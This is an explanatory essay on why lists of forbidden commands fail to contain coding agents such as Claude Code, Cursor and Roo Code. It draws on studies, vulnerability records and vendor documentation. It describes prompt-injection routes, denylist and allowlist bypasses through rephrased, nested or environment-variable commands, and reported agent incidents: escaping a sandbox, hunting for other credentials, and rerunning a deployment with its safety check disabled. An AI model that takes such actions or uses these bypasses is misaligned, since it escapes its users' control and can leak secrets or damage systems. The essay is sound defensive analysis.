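# Why lists of forbidden operations fail to contain coding agents

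## Coding agents, forbidden lists and the alternatives

A coding agent is an AI model that writes code and runs commands on a computer to complete a task. Examples include Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and Gemini CLI from Google. The developer describes the task in ordinary language, and the agent reads and edits files, runs programs and checks their output until the task seems finished. It often works on the developer's own machine with the developer's access, so a mistake or a hijacked session can delete work, leak passwords or damage systems that other people depend on. Containment means limiting what an agent can reach or change, whatever it tries to do.

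A common way to attempt containment is a denylist, which forbids the operations on it and permits all others. Developers have written denylists of commands, files, programming-language features and requests to the operating system. These lists are quick to write and easy to read, but they have a long record of failing, mostly because there was another way to do the forbidden thing that nobody had put on the list.

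### One task, five places for a rule

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test in a repository, the folder that holds a project's source code and its history. The agent opens the test and the code it exercises, runs the test suite, reads the error, edits a line or two and runs the suite again. It may also need to download a missing package from the internet. The repository also contains a file with the passwords to the production database, which the agent does not need for the fix and the developer wants it to leave alone. A rule protecting that file could be put in at least five places.

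The outermost check is on the command text. To run the tests, the agent writes a line for the shell, the program that turns typed commands into running processes, and the software around the model can compare that line with a set of patterns before anything starts. According to Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, a deny rule blocks a matching command, an ask rule prompts the user, and an allow rule lets the command through, with deny rules taking precedence. But the line that starts a test suite contains little more than the name of the test runner. What then runs depends on the test files, some of which the agent may have just rewritten. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a paper on approving agents' commands, includes in its threat model the possibility that scripts and build files may do more than the command text suggests.

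Rules can also be applied one level deeper, in the interpreter, the program that runs source code in a language such as Python. A rule there could remove the function that opens files, but its author must then know every other way to reach that function through the language. Introspection, which lets a running program examine its own objects, types and calls, makes it harder to know them all.

To open a file, a program in any language must make a system call, which is a request to the operating system's kernel. A filter on system calls works the same however the agent wrote the command, but it is coarse. The test suite constantly has to open files, so a filter that forbade opening them would block the repair as well as the leak.

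A file-path rule names the password file itself, which is closer to what the developer had in mind, but its protection depends on what enforces it. In Claude Code, a rule against reading a path covers the agent's built-in file tools and the file commands that the software recognises in the shell. Anthropic warns that the rule does not cover a Python script that opens the file on its own, so a Python test could still read the passwords. The company recommends its operating-system sandbox for restrictions that must apply to every process.

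The last place to apply a rule is the network, where it could restrict which machines the agent's programs may contact. Such a rule could stop a program that has read the passwords from sending them to a stranger. According to Anthropic's documentation, the sandbox for Claude Code passes traffic through a proxy, an intermediary program that checks the requested hostname against a list of approved ones.

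### Denylists, allowlists, capabilities and sandboxes

A denylist for this task might forbid opening the password file, deleting the repository and publishing changes to the copy that colleagues share, while allowing everything else. In *One Goal, Many Commands*, a study of agents' command denylists, Chen and Lin (2026) call such a list a "purely negative specification", which protects only against what its author thought to list. They add that a command rule matches the form of a command, but the command's effect is determined only when it runs. A bypass is a permitted operation that achieves an effect the list's author meant to prevent.

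An allowlist is a list of permitted operations, and the system refuses anything else or refers it to someone. For a coding agent, the list might include reading and writing the source and test folders, starting the test runner and fetching packages from one registry. An allowlist follows the rule of default deny, under which the system refuses access unless someone has explicitly granted it.

With either list, the agent can still name the password file and ask for it, and a checker has to decide whether to allow the request. Capabilities prevent the agent from making that request at all. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and gives the right to use it. Saltzer and Schroeder describe it as an "unforgeable ticket" in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial. The developer would give the agent one reference to the source folder and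 another to the package registry, and the agent would have no reference it could use to request the passwords. By contrast, an agent that runs under the developer's account has ambient authority, which is power that comes with the account and that nobody granted for the task.

A sandbox is an environment meant to limit what the code inside it can affect. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes one that restricts file and network access for each command and for every script or program the command starts. A sandbox can enforce a list of forbidden operations or a list of permitted ones, and real sandboxes mix the two. Claude Code's sandbox allows reading by default, confines writing to the workspace and denies network access by default, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*.

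### What a forgotten entry costs

An omission from a denylist is harder to notice than one from an allowlist. Suppose a developer writes a denylist that blocks the usual commands for printing a file but overlooks a less familiar one. No error appears, so the agent fixes the test, the developer moves on, and the gap stays until something goes through it. If the developer had instead written an allowlist and left out the package registry, the installation would fail within a minute, and the developer would see the error and add the entry.

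Saltzer and Schroeder called this design principle fail-safe defaults: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." They credited E. Glaser with suggesting it in 1965. They reasoned that the designers of a large system will think some objects through badly. A mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to refuse access, which is safe and soon noticed, while a mistake in one that excludes tends to allow access, which ordinary use may never reveal. They offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules, so a denylist is a reason to examine a design more closely but does not by itself prove that the design has a hole.

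Thirty years later Marcus Ranum, who had written a firewall product in 1994, made the case more bluntly. *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (2005) ranks "default permit" first and "enumerating badness", the habit of listing all the bad things one knows about, second. Ranum thought the habit had been reasonable when there were perhaps 15 well-known ways into a network and a person could consider each one. By 2005 a typical antivirus package recognised more than 75,000 viruses, while Ranum's own computer held about 30 legitimate programs, so listing the legitimate programs was less work. He saw a product that needs regular updates to its list of threats as a symptom of the mistake.

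That arithmetic depends on the good things being few and known in advance. When IT executives told Ranum that their networks were too complicated for this approach, he replied that a chief technology officer ought to know what the technology was doing. His reply works less well for a coding agent, which is useful largely because it puts together commands that nobody listed beforehand. The survey *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that tight permissions can keep agents from finishing tasks that need different tools in different contexts.

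In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured how much such restrictions hinder coding agents. They ran 12 agents on 89 benchmark tasks, once without restrictions and again under a strict policy that combined a network allowlist, a mostly read-only filesystem and an unprivileged account. Under the policy, success rates fell by between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points, seven tasks became impossible, and one agent's cost per task rose by 167%. The researchers did not separate the effects of the three restrictions, but refused network requests were the most common kind of blocked action. The benchmark's reference solutions used 30 internet domains, 21 of which were missing from the general-purpose network allowlist of 205. The missing domains alone made only one task impossible, because equivalent material for the others was available from hosts on the list.

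An allowlist can fail dangerously when an entry is broader than its author realised. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands. The company counts 5% who allowed any command and another 43% whose rules let an interpreter run whatever the agent gave it, which is nearly as permissive. An allowlist is safer than a forbidden list when people forget an entry, but it doesn't protect them from entries they write carelessly.

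### What puts pressure on the list

A gap in a list of forbidden operations matters only if someone, or the agent itself, finds it. Anthropic sorts agent risks by source into user misuse, external attackers and model misbehaviour. Misuse can be malicious or careless, and it includes a developer telling the agent to get past a check because they find it annoying.

External attackers can reach an agent through its tools, its files or the network. They typically use prompt injection, hiding instructions in material the agent reads so that the agent follows them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling the screening system to approve it. In the failing-test example, the text could be in a project's documentation or in a package the agent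 downloads. A language model has no inherent separation between data and instructions, since it predicts the next piece of text from everything before it, and David C concludes that developers may never eliminate the problem entirely. He recommends deterministic safeguards that constrain what the system can do, and warns against denylisting suspicious phrases because an attacker can reword them endlessly.

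Recent models resist injection far better than earlier ones did. In a test that Anthropic commissioned in 2026, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models with a second model checking their actions. But the testers had tuned those attacks on an older model, and an attacker who can keep adjusting does better. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and that 5–6% had succeeded after 100 adaptive attempts. The attacker may also have read the denylist. Chen and Lin assume so because projects often keep these lists in the same repository as the source code.

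Anthropic uses "model misbehaviour" to mean harmful action that no one asked for, whether or not the model has any malice. It writes that more capable models err less often but also discover routes that no one foresaw, many of which go around "restrictions nobody thought to write down". The company has seen its models escape a sandbox to complete a task. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* adds more ordinary cases adapted from an internal incident log. One agent hit an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. When a safety check failed before a deployment, another agent retried with the check switched off.

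The experiment by Davidovich and colleagues shows how ordinary this is. Nobody told the agents about the policy, so they saw a restriction only as a failed operation. They rarely gave up. On the tasks that remained solvable, the share of runs that stopped early rose from 2.4% to 2.7%. For two tasks, the researchers read 200 restricted runs by a single agent and attributed 97% of the cost increase to workarounds, such as building a tool from source when the usual download failed. These workarounds stayed within the policy and did no harm. But an agent that treats a refusal as a bug to work around will treat a denylist the same way, and the list's author must have anticipated what it tries next.

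Telling the agent its limits does help. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four agent products harmless requests in 500 scenarios and counted actions beyond what the user had authorised, such as deleting the only backup of a set of credentials during a tidy-up. Three products that proceed largely on their own took such actions in 5.4–27.7% of runs, depending on the product and model, against 0.2–4.5% for OpenHands, which asks before continuing. On paired scenarios, Claude Code's rate was 0.0% when the prompt spelled out the authorised scope and 17.1% when it didn't. A written limit can evidently prevent many unauthorised actions by an agent that is trying to cooperate, even when nothing enforces it.

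### Why approval does not fill the gap

As a second defence, many agents ask the user about any command that their lists neither allow nor forbid. Claude Code at first asked before every write, shell command and network access. Usage data then showed that users approved roughly 93% of the prompts, and Anthropic concluded that the more approvals people see, the less attention they pay to each, which is usually called approval fatigue. By August 2026 Anthropic put the approval rate at 97%.

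A high approval rate proves little by itself, since most of the commands are presumably harmless. Anthropic also reports a controlled study, which is stronger evidence. It paid 1,053 professional testers to work through coding sessions and replaced one permission prompt in each with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published the result to justify replacing the prompts, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so a developer guarding a live database may well do better. Even so, the refusal rate would have to be much higher for the prompt to be a dependable barrier.

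Even a person who reads every approval prompt carefully can approve something harmful. They mostly see the same command text that the denylist checked, and the command to run a test suite looks harmless whatever the tests contain. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* points out that the command or the files can also change between approval and execution.

Anthropic has responded by making a classifier, a model that judges each proposed action, the default reviewer on several plans. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the testers' study. In an earlier evaluation on 52 real cases of overeager behaviour, it missed 17%, and Anthropic describes it as one layer of protection inside a sandbox, not a substitute for the sandbox. Chen and Lin conclude that under the older arrangement, in which users review actions themselves, the denylist becomes the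 main protection when users approve nearly everything.

### Boundary, reminder or alarm

Whether a denylist is adequate depends on whether it is used as a reminder, an alarm or a boundary. A reminder steers a cooperative agent away from known mistakes. An alarm alerts someone when an agent attempts a listed operation. A boundary has to hold whatever the agent tries, even when an attacker has read the list and is choosing the commands.

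Saltzer and Schroeder already distinguished protection from features that prevent mistakes, and thought it an error to claim that such features provide any security. Course slides from UT Austin describe patterns that block command strings as guardrails against accidents. Anthropic concedes that a deny rule on a command "isn't a security boundary around the program". All of this concerns command text, which is probably the least promising of the five places for a rule. A list of system calls or language features has fewer and better-documented operations to cover, so the people writing it might in principle think of everything. Whether a denylist at any of these levels can serve as the boundary depends partly on what people have managed to build and partly on what any checker could do.

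## A test of 1,709 command denylists

A denylist may fail because it is badly written, so Chen and Lin studied how common such failures are. They collected 1,709 command denylists from public GitHub projects and compared them with the programs on an ordinary Linux system. They looked at seven kinds of file operation, such as reading or deleting a file. Depending on the operation, 69.0% to 98.6% of the lists that targeted it left out at least one command that performs it.

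### What counts as a gap

A deny rule checks the text of a command, usually a program's name and some arguments, but the developer mostly cares about what happens to the files. Chen and Lin call this an operation, meaning a change in the system's state, such as a file disappearing or its contents appearing in the terminal. One program can perform several operations, and many programs can perform the same one, so a list of commands may not match the operation its author had in mind.

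Suppose a machine has eight programs, A to H, that can all print the contents of a file. A developer wants to keep an agent from reading a password file and writes a denylist that blocks A to F. The agent can still print the file with G or H, so each is a bypass, even if it works exactly as its manual describes and printing files is a minor part of its purpose.

Chen and Lin put this formally. In slightly simpler notation than theirs, let C be the set of commands available on one machine, with every possible choice of arguments. Write P(c, o) if command c performs operation o, and B(L, c) if the list L blocks c. The list targets an operation if it blocks at least one command that performs it:

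∃c ∈ C: P(c, o) ∧ B(L, c)

The list fully blocks the operation if it targets it and also blocks every command that performs it:

∀c ∈ C: P(c, o) ⇒ B(L, c)

It incompletely blocks the operation if it targets it but lets through at least one command that performs it:

∃c ∈ C: P(c, o) ∧ ¬B(L, c)

The paper's formula for full blocking has a stray negation before its last term. Read literally, it would require the list to block none of the commands that perform the operation, a condition that no list targeting the operation could meet.

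A list that covers seven of the eight programs fails, just like a list that covers one, because an attacker needs only one route. But Chen and Lin don't count a list that covers none of the eight as a failure. They assume its author didn't mind the agent printing files, and they leave the list out of the calculation for that operation.

The definition also applies to one machine at a time. If the developer adds G and H, the list is complete, but it becomes incomplete without any edit if somebody installs a ninth program that can print a file.

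### The lists and the test machine

Chen and Lin took the lists from the settings files that developers store alongside their code. They found Claude Code denylists in 24,453 repositories and drew 1,000 at random to limit the experiment's running time. They added 573 lists for OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, and 136 for Codex, whose command rules were still experimental. The 1,709 lists contain 13,332 rules, an average of just under eight each.

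The sample consists of lists that people publish with a project, so it would have missed most of the personal lists that developers keep in their home folders. The study left out GitHub's Copilot CLI and Google's Antigravity for much the same reason. The sample also underrepresents Claude Code, which accounts for about 95% of the repositories in which Chen and Lin found denylists but only 59% of the sample. The pooled percentages therefore give the other two agents extra weight, but this probably matters little because the rates were high for all three.

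The seven operations are reading, writing, creating, deleting and copying a file, changing its permissions, and changing its owner or group. Moving a file isn't included because it amounts to copying it and deleting the original. Running code isn't included either, because it has no single effect on the file system that an observer could look for. If a developer had blocked a command to stop the agent from running code, Chen and Lin scored the denylist on the file operations that the command can perform.

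The test machine was a container running Debian 13.5, a common version of Linux, with its standard programs. Chen and Lin used a language model to list the operations that each command might perform, and counted only those whose effects they observed in a sandbox.

### How many lists had gaps

The range from 69.0% to 98.6% covers seven percentages, one for each operation, and each has its own denominator. The percentage for deletion, for example, is the share of lists with a gap among those that target deletion. Chen and Lin's abstract shortens this to say that 69.0–98.6% of the denylists are fragile. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, repeats the range in much the same form, as if it described how fragile the lists themselves are.

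The difference matters because a list that fully blocks changes of ownership but leaves a gap in deletion counts as a success for one operation and a failure for the other. The paper doesn't report how many of the 1,709 lists have a gap somewhere, and the seven percentages alone aren't enough to work it out. If most of the short lists with a single target were complete and most of the long ones weren't, the share of lists with a gap could even be below 69.0%.

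Still, the rates are high for every operation. Chen and Lin write that even a well-maintained denylist built into Claude Code can overlook bypass commands. Their running example is a project's list of seven rules meant to stop the agent printing files that typically hold passwords and other settings. The rules cover the obvious programs for displaying a file but miss others that can display one while doing a different job. Chen and Lin reported their findings to Anthropic and to that project, and the reports were still under review when they wrote the paper.

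Chen and Lin checked whether well-known projects, whose settings more people read, had fewer gaps. They grouped the lists by the number of stars, or public bookmarks, that GitHub users had given each project. Projects with at least 1,000 stars had the lowest rate of gaps for four of the seven operations, but every group's rate was at least 44.4% for every operation.

The top group by stars contains only 11 lists, and some of them may not target a given operation. Four lists out of nine would give a rate of 44.4%, so a different result for just one list would have moved it by 11 points. By contrast, 1,629 of the lists come from projects with fewer than 100 stars. The study therefore provides good evidence about small projects but very little about famous ones.

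The breakdown by agent is similarly weak for Codex, which has 136 lists. The rates stayed above 46.2% for all three agents, and no agent did consistently better than the others. That is unsurprising if the gaps come from the number of commands on a Linux system, which doesn't depend on the agent.

### Why the commands were missing

Chen and Lin tested three explanations. They didn't interview any denylist authors, so each test relies on indirect evidence of what those authors knew or wanted.

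One explanation is that the people who wrote the denylists had never heard of the missing commands. To test this, Chen and Lin used a survey of the software on Debian machines to rank commands by popularity, then estimated how likely a command at each rank was to be a bypass. Less popular commands were more likely to be bypasses, and the trend was steepest for reading, writing and creating files. For deletion, popularity made essentially no difference. They conclude that unfamiliarity with the commands is a cause of the omissions.

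That seems plausible, but the test is weaker evidence for it than it looks, because it only measures whether a command got past at least one list. In a related comparison of 144 commands, about three-quarters each got past roughly 280 or more lists. With so many incomplete lists, almost every command that can perform an operation will be missing from at least one of them. The trend may therefore arise partly because obscure commands are more often able to perform these operations, regardless of what the list writers knew. A better test would include only commands that can perform the same operation, such as reading a file, and measure whether lists omit the obscure ones more often.

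Another explanation is that authors leave some versatile commands off their lists because the commands are useful. Suppose program G builds the project and can also print a file. An author who knows this may still leave G off the list, since blocking it would stop the build. Chen and Lin compared 35 commands that perform more than one of the seven operations with 109 that perform only one. The median versatile command got past 664 lists, against 281 for the median single-operation command. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.006), but the effect size was 0.30 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is small by the paper's convention.

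This result fits the explanation but doesn't establish it. The researchers added up the lists each command bypassed across all seven operations, so a command that performs three of them had three chances to be counted. Versatile commands would therefore have had higher totals even if every omission had been an oversight.

It would be useful to know how much each cause contributes, because they call for different remedies. If developers left a command out because they didn't know about it, a longer list would help. If they left it out because the agent needs it, adding it to the list would block that use too. Developers could try to block only the harmful use by matching the command's arguments as well as its name. But Anthropic warns that such patterns are fragile in Claude Code, since the same request can be written with its options in another order or with part of it stored in a variable.

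Chen and Lin rejected the remaining explanation, that a command's name and usual purpose hide what it can do. They tested it using short community-written help pages that describe each command's most common uses. Among commands whose page mentions the operation, 40.1% were bypasses, compared with 5.7% of the others. They infer that the commands missing from the denylists were mostly "documented in plain sight".

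The inference doesn't follow from those two percentages. A command whose help page mentions reading files is more likely to be able to read files, and so more likely to be a bypass. The explanation depends on which group contains most of the bypasses, and that depends on the size of the groups. To take invented sizes, if 100 commands advertised an operation and 1,000 did not, the same rates would give about 40 bypasses in the first group and 57 in the second. Without the real sizes, the hidden-purpose explanation could still be right. The percentages do show that denylist authors overlook many commands whose help pages mention the forbidden operation.

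### What it would take to finish a list

For each incomplete list, Chen and Lin counted the commands its author would have to add to fully block an operation on the test machine.

| Operation | Fewest to add | Average | Most to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a file | 200 | 217 | 222 |
| Writing to a file | 5 | 97 | 106 |
| Creating a file | 63 | 98 | 180 |
| Deleting a file | 38 | 54 | 58 |
| Copying a file | 27 | 39 | 40 |
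| Changing permissions | 1 | 3 | 13 |
| Changing owner or group | 7 | 11 | 12 |

Reading is by far the worst case. The lists typically have about eight rules, and they would need an average of 217 more commands to block every way of reading a file. At least one list lacked 222 commands, so the machine must have at least 223, counting the one or more that the list did block. The most complete list still lacked 200. If the total isn't much above 223, that list covered roughly a tenth of the ways to read a file.

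A denylist for permissions and ownership is much easier to complete. It needs three more entries, which take a few minutes to add, so a careful developer might finish it. This fits Ranum's remark that listing the bad things was reasonable when there were perhaps 15 of them. But developers usually worry more about losing or leaking a file than about who owns it. More of the lists in the study target deletion than any other operation, and deletion needs 54 more commands on average.

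A list's author would have to add 180 commands on average, and 603 in the worst case, to close the gaps in every operation the list targets. The average is lower than the figure for reading alone, presumably because many lists don't target reading.

The paper doesn't explain a discrepancy in its figures. Its comparison of versatile and single-purpose commands covers 144 commands in total, yet a list needs 217 more to block reading alone. The larger figure may count some programs more than once, or the comparison may have left some out. The repair figures are best taken as a rough guide to how many commands a list would need to add.

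Even a very careful author would probably miss a route. Suppose an author blocks each of 217 routes with probability 0.99, independently of the rest. The probability of blocking all of them is 0.99²¹⁷, or about 0.11, and the author would miss about two on average. To have a 90% chance of a complete list, the author would need to block each route with a probability of about 0.9995.

Real omissions aren't independent. Someone who thinks of one program may well think of related ones, and a broad pattern can match many commands at once. If the chance of covering each route is still 0.99, this clustering would usually raise the probability of a complete list above 0.11. But the list still needs every entry, and an author taking ordinary care over hundreds of entries tends to leave one out.

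Software could do much of the searching. The full evaluation of 1,709 lists took three hours and $25 in model fees, so a vendor could afford to repeat it for each new version of Debian. That would help with commands nobody had heard of, but not with the ones developers need for other work. The result would also be out of date on any machine with extra software installed.

In Claude Code, a deny rule that names the shell tool without a pattern removes the tool from the model's context, so the agent can't run any shell commands with it. This blocks the 217 missing commands, but it also stops the agent from using the shell to run the test suite.

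### Accidents and attackers

Chen and Lin write that a list with a gap "provides no effective protection", because an attacker can use a command that isn't on it. This is right if someone who has read the list chooses the commands, but too harsh if the developer only wants to stop the agent from running harmful commands by mistake.

If an agent left to itself uses A to F of the eight programs for 99 out of 100 file reads and G or H for the other, the developer's list stops 99% of accidental reads of the password file. It doesn't stop an attacker who can steer the agent to G. The gap the study measures is the same in both cases. If Chen and Lin are right that lists mostly miss unfamiliar commands, lists meant to prevent accidents work better than that gap suggests, since an agent presumably uses unfamiliar commands less often.

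How much it favours them depends on what the agent does after a refusal. An agent that looks for a workaround, like those in the experiment by Davidovich and colleagues, may try B after A and reach G within a minute, even without an attacker. The 99% figure would then apply only to the first attempt.

It is also unclear what the developers wanted their lists to prevent. Chen and Lin acknowledge that finding out would take in-depth interviews. They instead assume that a developer who wants to prevent an operation will block at least one command that performs it, and that developers keep their lists short so as not to obstruct ordinary work. Both assumptions are reasonable, but they don't distinguish a developer who wants to prevent every deletion from one who only wants to block a particular command that the agent has misused. The treatment of running code adds to the uncertainty, because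 a developer who blocks an interpreter on the grounds that it can do anything gets a score for each of the file operations it can perform, including some the developer may never have considered.

Yan's study of 481 CLAUDE.md files, in which developers give Claude Code instructions in plain language, offers some indirect evidence of what developers intend. Some security rules in those files forbid a particular command, and others forbid an outcome, such as committing secrets to the repository. Yan found that a deny rule matches the first kind well, but Claude Code's built-in controls can't recognise a secret in the content of a commit. Only about 4–16% of the security rules that Yan's method retrieved had a matching built-in control, depending on how close the match had to be. The method missed about a third of the eligible rules, so the true share could be somewhat different. Even so, developers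 evidently want many things that they can't write as deny rules, so their denylists are an incomplete record of their intentions.

Chen and Lin also tested the denylists separately from the protections around them. One of those protections in Claude Code is user approval, which they discount because users approve about 93% of permission prompts.

The omission is more serious for Codex. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, the rules control which commands the agent can run outside its sandbox. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* says the company uses them to let common harmless commands run outside the sandbox without approval and to block or review specific dangerous ones. A command missing from such a list doesn't automatically get full access to the machine, because the operating system still enforces the sandbox, which typically limits the agent to the current workspace. The gap can still matter,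 particularly for files inside the workspace.

OpenCode has no sandbox behind its lists, so a command that one of its 573 lists misses is likely to do the most damage. OpenCode's developers also warn most plainly against relying on the lists. Its *Security* policy says the permission system is meant to keep users aware of what the agent is doing and is "not designed to provide security isolation". It tells users who need isolation to run the agent inside a container.

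Other limits of the study make the problem look smaller than it is. Chen and Lin left out network operations, including sending stolen data to another machine, which is often how data that has been read gets leaked. They also counted only commands that perform an operation without help from a second command. And a language model can't be expected to list every command that works. They therefore call their counts a lower bound. This is true of the number of commands that can perform an operation, since they observed each one doing it, but not of the number of lists that fail to do what their authors wanted, which depends on the inferred intentions.

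UT Austin's course slides *Permissions and sandboxing* include a denylist that nobody should judge as a boundary. The instructor lets the agent run any command except about 20 that could cause classic disasters, such as erasing a disk. Chen and Lin's test would very probably find gaps in this list, which would hardly surprise the instructor, who warns in the slides that the list can't block what it doesn't match. The instructor relies on other habits to limit the damage, including keeping all important work in a remote copy and reviewing the agent's changes, and tells students not to start with this arrangement.

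The seven-rule list that protects one kind of file is harder to excuse. Its author evidently thought of several ways to print the same file and tried to block them all, which looks much more like an attempt to set a boundary. Leaking a password also does damage the first time it happens, and a remote copy can't undo it, so Chen and Lin's standard is the right one for a list like this.

A denylist meant to prevent accidents is best judged by how much harm it prevents in ordinary work. A researcher could measure this by giving agents the same tasks with and without the list and counting how often they deleted or exposed something they shouldn't have. Chen and Lin tested commands one at a time and didn't run any agents on tasks, so we can't use their results to estimate how much harm a list prevents.

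## Command rules in Cursor and other coding agents

In Chen and Lin's study, a denylist failed when it omitted a program. The denylist in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in coding agent, also failed on programs that users had listed, because the agent could write the same command in a form the software didn't recognise. In July 2025, Cursor replaced the denylist with an allowlist, which had the same weakness. Cursor now relies mainly on a sandbox and a classifier, though some users want the denylist back.

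### From a denylist to an allowlist

Cursor's agent originally required the user's approval before running any terminal command. According to Cursor's *Changelog*, version 0.44 added a "Yolo Mode" in which the agent could run terminal commands automatically. Users could also set a denylist, and Cursor would run any command not on it without approval.

In July 2025, a user named tumeden reported in *Agent Bypasses Denylist* that Cursor's denylist had failed. The user had added npm, a tool for installing and running JavaScript packages, to the list because the agent kept starting a server at unwelcome moments. The agent still started the server through npm, using a differently phrased command. The phrasing was ordinary, so the agent may not have been trying to evade the denylist. Someone replied on Cursor's forum that the report had gone to the development team.

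The security firm Backslash found several more ways to write a denied command so that the denylist missed it, as The Hacker News (2025) reported. Another security firm, HiddenLayer, found that an attacker could hide instructions in a project's README file that exploited the weak denylist to steal the developer's credentials.

Cursor responded by removing the denylist in version 1.3, and its *Changelog* lists the removal among that release's security improvements. The 1.3.0 build is dated 23 July 2025, 20 days after the build tumeden was using. In *Executes commands without permission*, another user, positron, complained that the new version had deleted a file without authorisation. Positron was told to check the settings against the allowlist because the denylist was being phased out.

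Cursor could have updated its checker to block the phrasings that Backslash found, but any new phrasing it didn't recognise would still have run without a prompt. With an allowlist, the user has to approve an unfamiliar command, unless the checker recognises part of the line and lets it run without checking the rest.

### Flaws in the allowlist

Attackers could also bypass Cursor's allowlist. According to *CVE-2025-54131 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), an attacker could embed an unlisted command in a permitted one, and Cursor would run both without approval. The attack required a successful prompt injection and affected only people who had switched from approving every command to using an allowlist. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 1.3, the same release that removed the denylist.

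HiddenLayer (2025) reported a further allowlist flaw, which Cursor had fixed by early November. Cursor replied that the allowlist was "best-effort, not a security boundary" and recommended its sandbox. It had already written in its October 2025 documentation that it didn't consider the allowlist a security control.

According to MITRE's *Cursor has a Terminal Tool Allowlist Bypass via Environment Variables* (2026), the official record of CVE-2026-22708, Cursor versions before 2.3 ran some built-in shell commands that weren't on the allowlist and that the user hadn't approved. These commands could change environment variables, which are settings that other programs read. An attacker could use prompt injection to change one of these settings and alter what a trusted command did later, even though the command's text stayed the same. The flaw became public in January 2026, and the record lists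 its severity as 7.2 out of 10, or High.

Researchers reported the flaw to Cursor in August 2025, according to Docker, which sells a sandbox for coding agents. The fix took five months. Cursor now asks for approval whenever its parser, the software that breaks a command into its parts, can't classify something.

### A sandbox behind the list

By then, Cursor had begun to rely on sandboxing for protection. Cursor's *Browser Controls, Plan Mode, and Hooks* describes how version 1.7 ran unlisted commands in a sandbox when users were in allowlist mode, instead of asking them to approve each one. Sandboxed commands could read and write the project folder but had no internet access. Cursor's *New Coding Model and Agent Interface* announced that version 2.0 made the sandbox the default on macOS.

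Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* reports that users had allowed commands that gave the agent more power than they intended, including some that looked harmless. Cursor therefore chose to have the operating system enforce the limits, although a much more detailed allowlist might have narrowed those permissions.

The list still matters because version 2.0 sends only unlisted shell commands to the sandbox. If the checker wrongly matches a harmful command to a listed one, the harmful command presumably runs outside the sandbox. The sandbox has also had vulnerabilities, including two high-severity escapes on macOS that Backslash Security's *The Three Feeds of Cursor's Security Fixes* (2026) describes.

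Cursor made Auto-review its recommended default mode on 29 May 2026, according to its *Run Modes*. Allowlisted commands still run immediately, and other shell commands run in a sandbox where possible. A classifier reviews the rest. It can open a script before deciding whether to let a command run it, according to Gomes and McPeak's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*.

Gomes and McPeak tested the classifier on 6,122 labelled actions from their own developers' sessions, and on invented cases such as an agent reading secrets or following untrusted instructions. In use, it blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. They compare the 7% with the roughly 40% of actions previously blocked for some business customers, but a share of chats and a share of actions aren't really comparable. They also don't report how often the classifier allows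 something harmful, which a developer would need to know before relying on it. Cursor's *Agent Security* describes all the company's run modes as "best-effort guardrails rather than a hard security boundary".

### Why the checker and the shell disagree

Cursor's command lists all depended on a checker that read each line as text before the shell did. A crude checker looks only at the start of the line. The forum thread *Serious permissions model for auto-run commands* describes the resulting problem in an early version of the allowlist. The agent often changed folder and then ran a second command on the same line, so allowing the harmless folder change would also have allowed the second command, which in the poster's project changed live infrastructure.

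A better checker splits the line into separate commands and looks up each one. To do this reliably, it has to determine what the shell will do with the text. Before starting a program, the shell interprets quotation marks, replaces variables with their values and redirects output where instructed. It may also run one command to produce part of another. So a line that looks like one command can start several, and a program's name may not appear until the shell has put it together.

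The difference between the two readings can be written down in a few symbols. Let N(t) be the set of programs that the checker finds in a line of text t, and let R(t) be the set that the shell actually starts. With a denylist D, the checker approves the line if N(t) ∩ D = ∅, meaning that it finds no forbidden program. But the user needs R(t) ∩ D = ∅. With an allowlist A, the checker approves the line if N(t) ⊆ A, meaning that every program it finds is permitted, while the user needs R(t) ⊆ A. In both cases, approval guarantees what the user needs if the checker finds everything that the shell starts:

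R(t) ⊆ N(t)

Both allowlists and denylists can fail if the checker misses even one program, however carefully the user chose the entries. Default deny doesn't help with a program the checker doesn't detect.

A checker can treat any line it can't fully interpret as unapproved, as Cursor did after the January 2026 flaw. This is easier with an allowlist, where anything unrecognised already needs approval. A denylist could follow the same rule, but users would then get prompts for complicated harmless commands, and they choose a denylist to avoid prompts.

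Even a perfect parser wouldn't be enough, because a command's effect also depends on what happened earlier. In the January flaw, the trusted command was what it appeared to be, but an earlier change to a setting made it dangerous.

Even when the checker and the shell interpret a command the same way, the list can fail because a permitted program can start others. OSV's *CVE-2025-58374* (2025), a vulnerability record, describes such a case in the open-source agent Roo Code, whose default allowlist included a command for installing packages. Packages can include scripts that run during installation, so a malicious package could run its own code without approval if the user had turned on automatic approval. The record covers versions up to 3.25.23, which suggests that the maintainers corrected the default soon afterwards.

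### The same problem in other agents

Roo Code's later vulnerabilities show how hard it is to parse commands the same way the shell does. In August 2025, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-57771* (2025), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, described shell syntax that Roo Code's parser mishandled, allowing extra commands to run alongside an approved one. The maintainers fixed this in version 3.25.5. Two weeks later, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-58370* (2025) described a similar flaw in how the parser handled variables, which the maintainers fixed in 3.26.0. In July 2026, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-63108* (2026) described nested commands that got past both the allowlist and the denylist.

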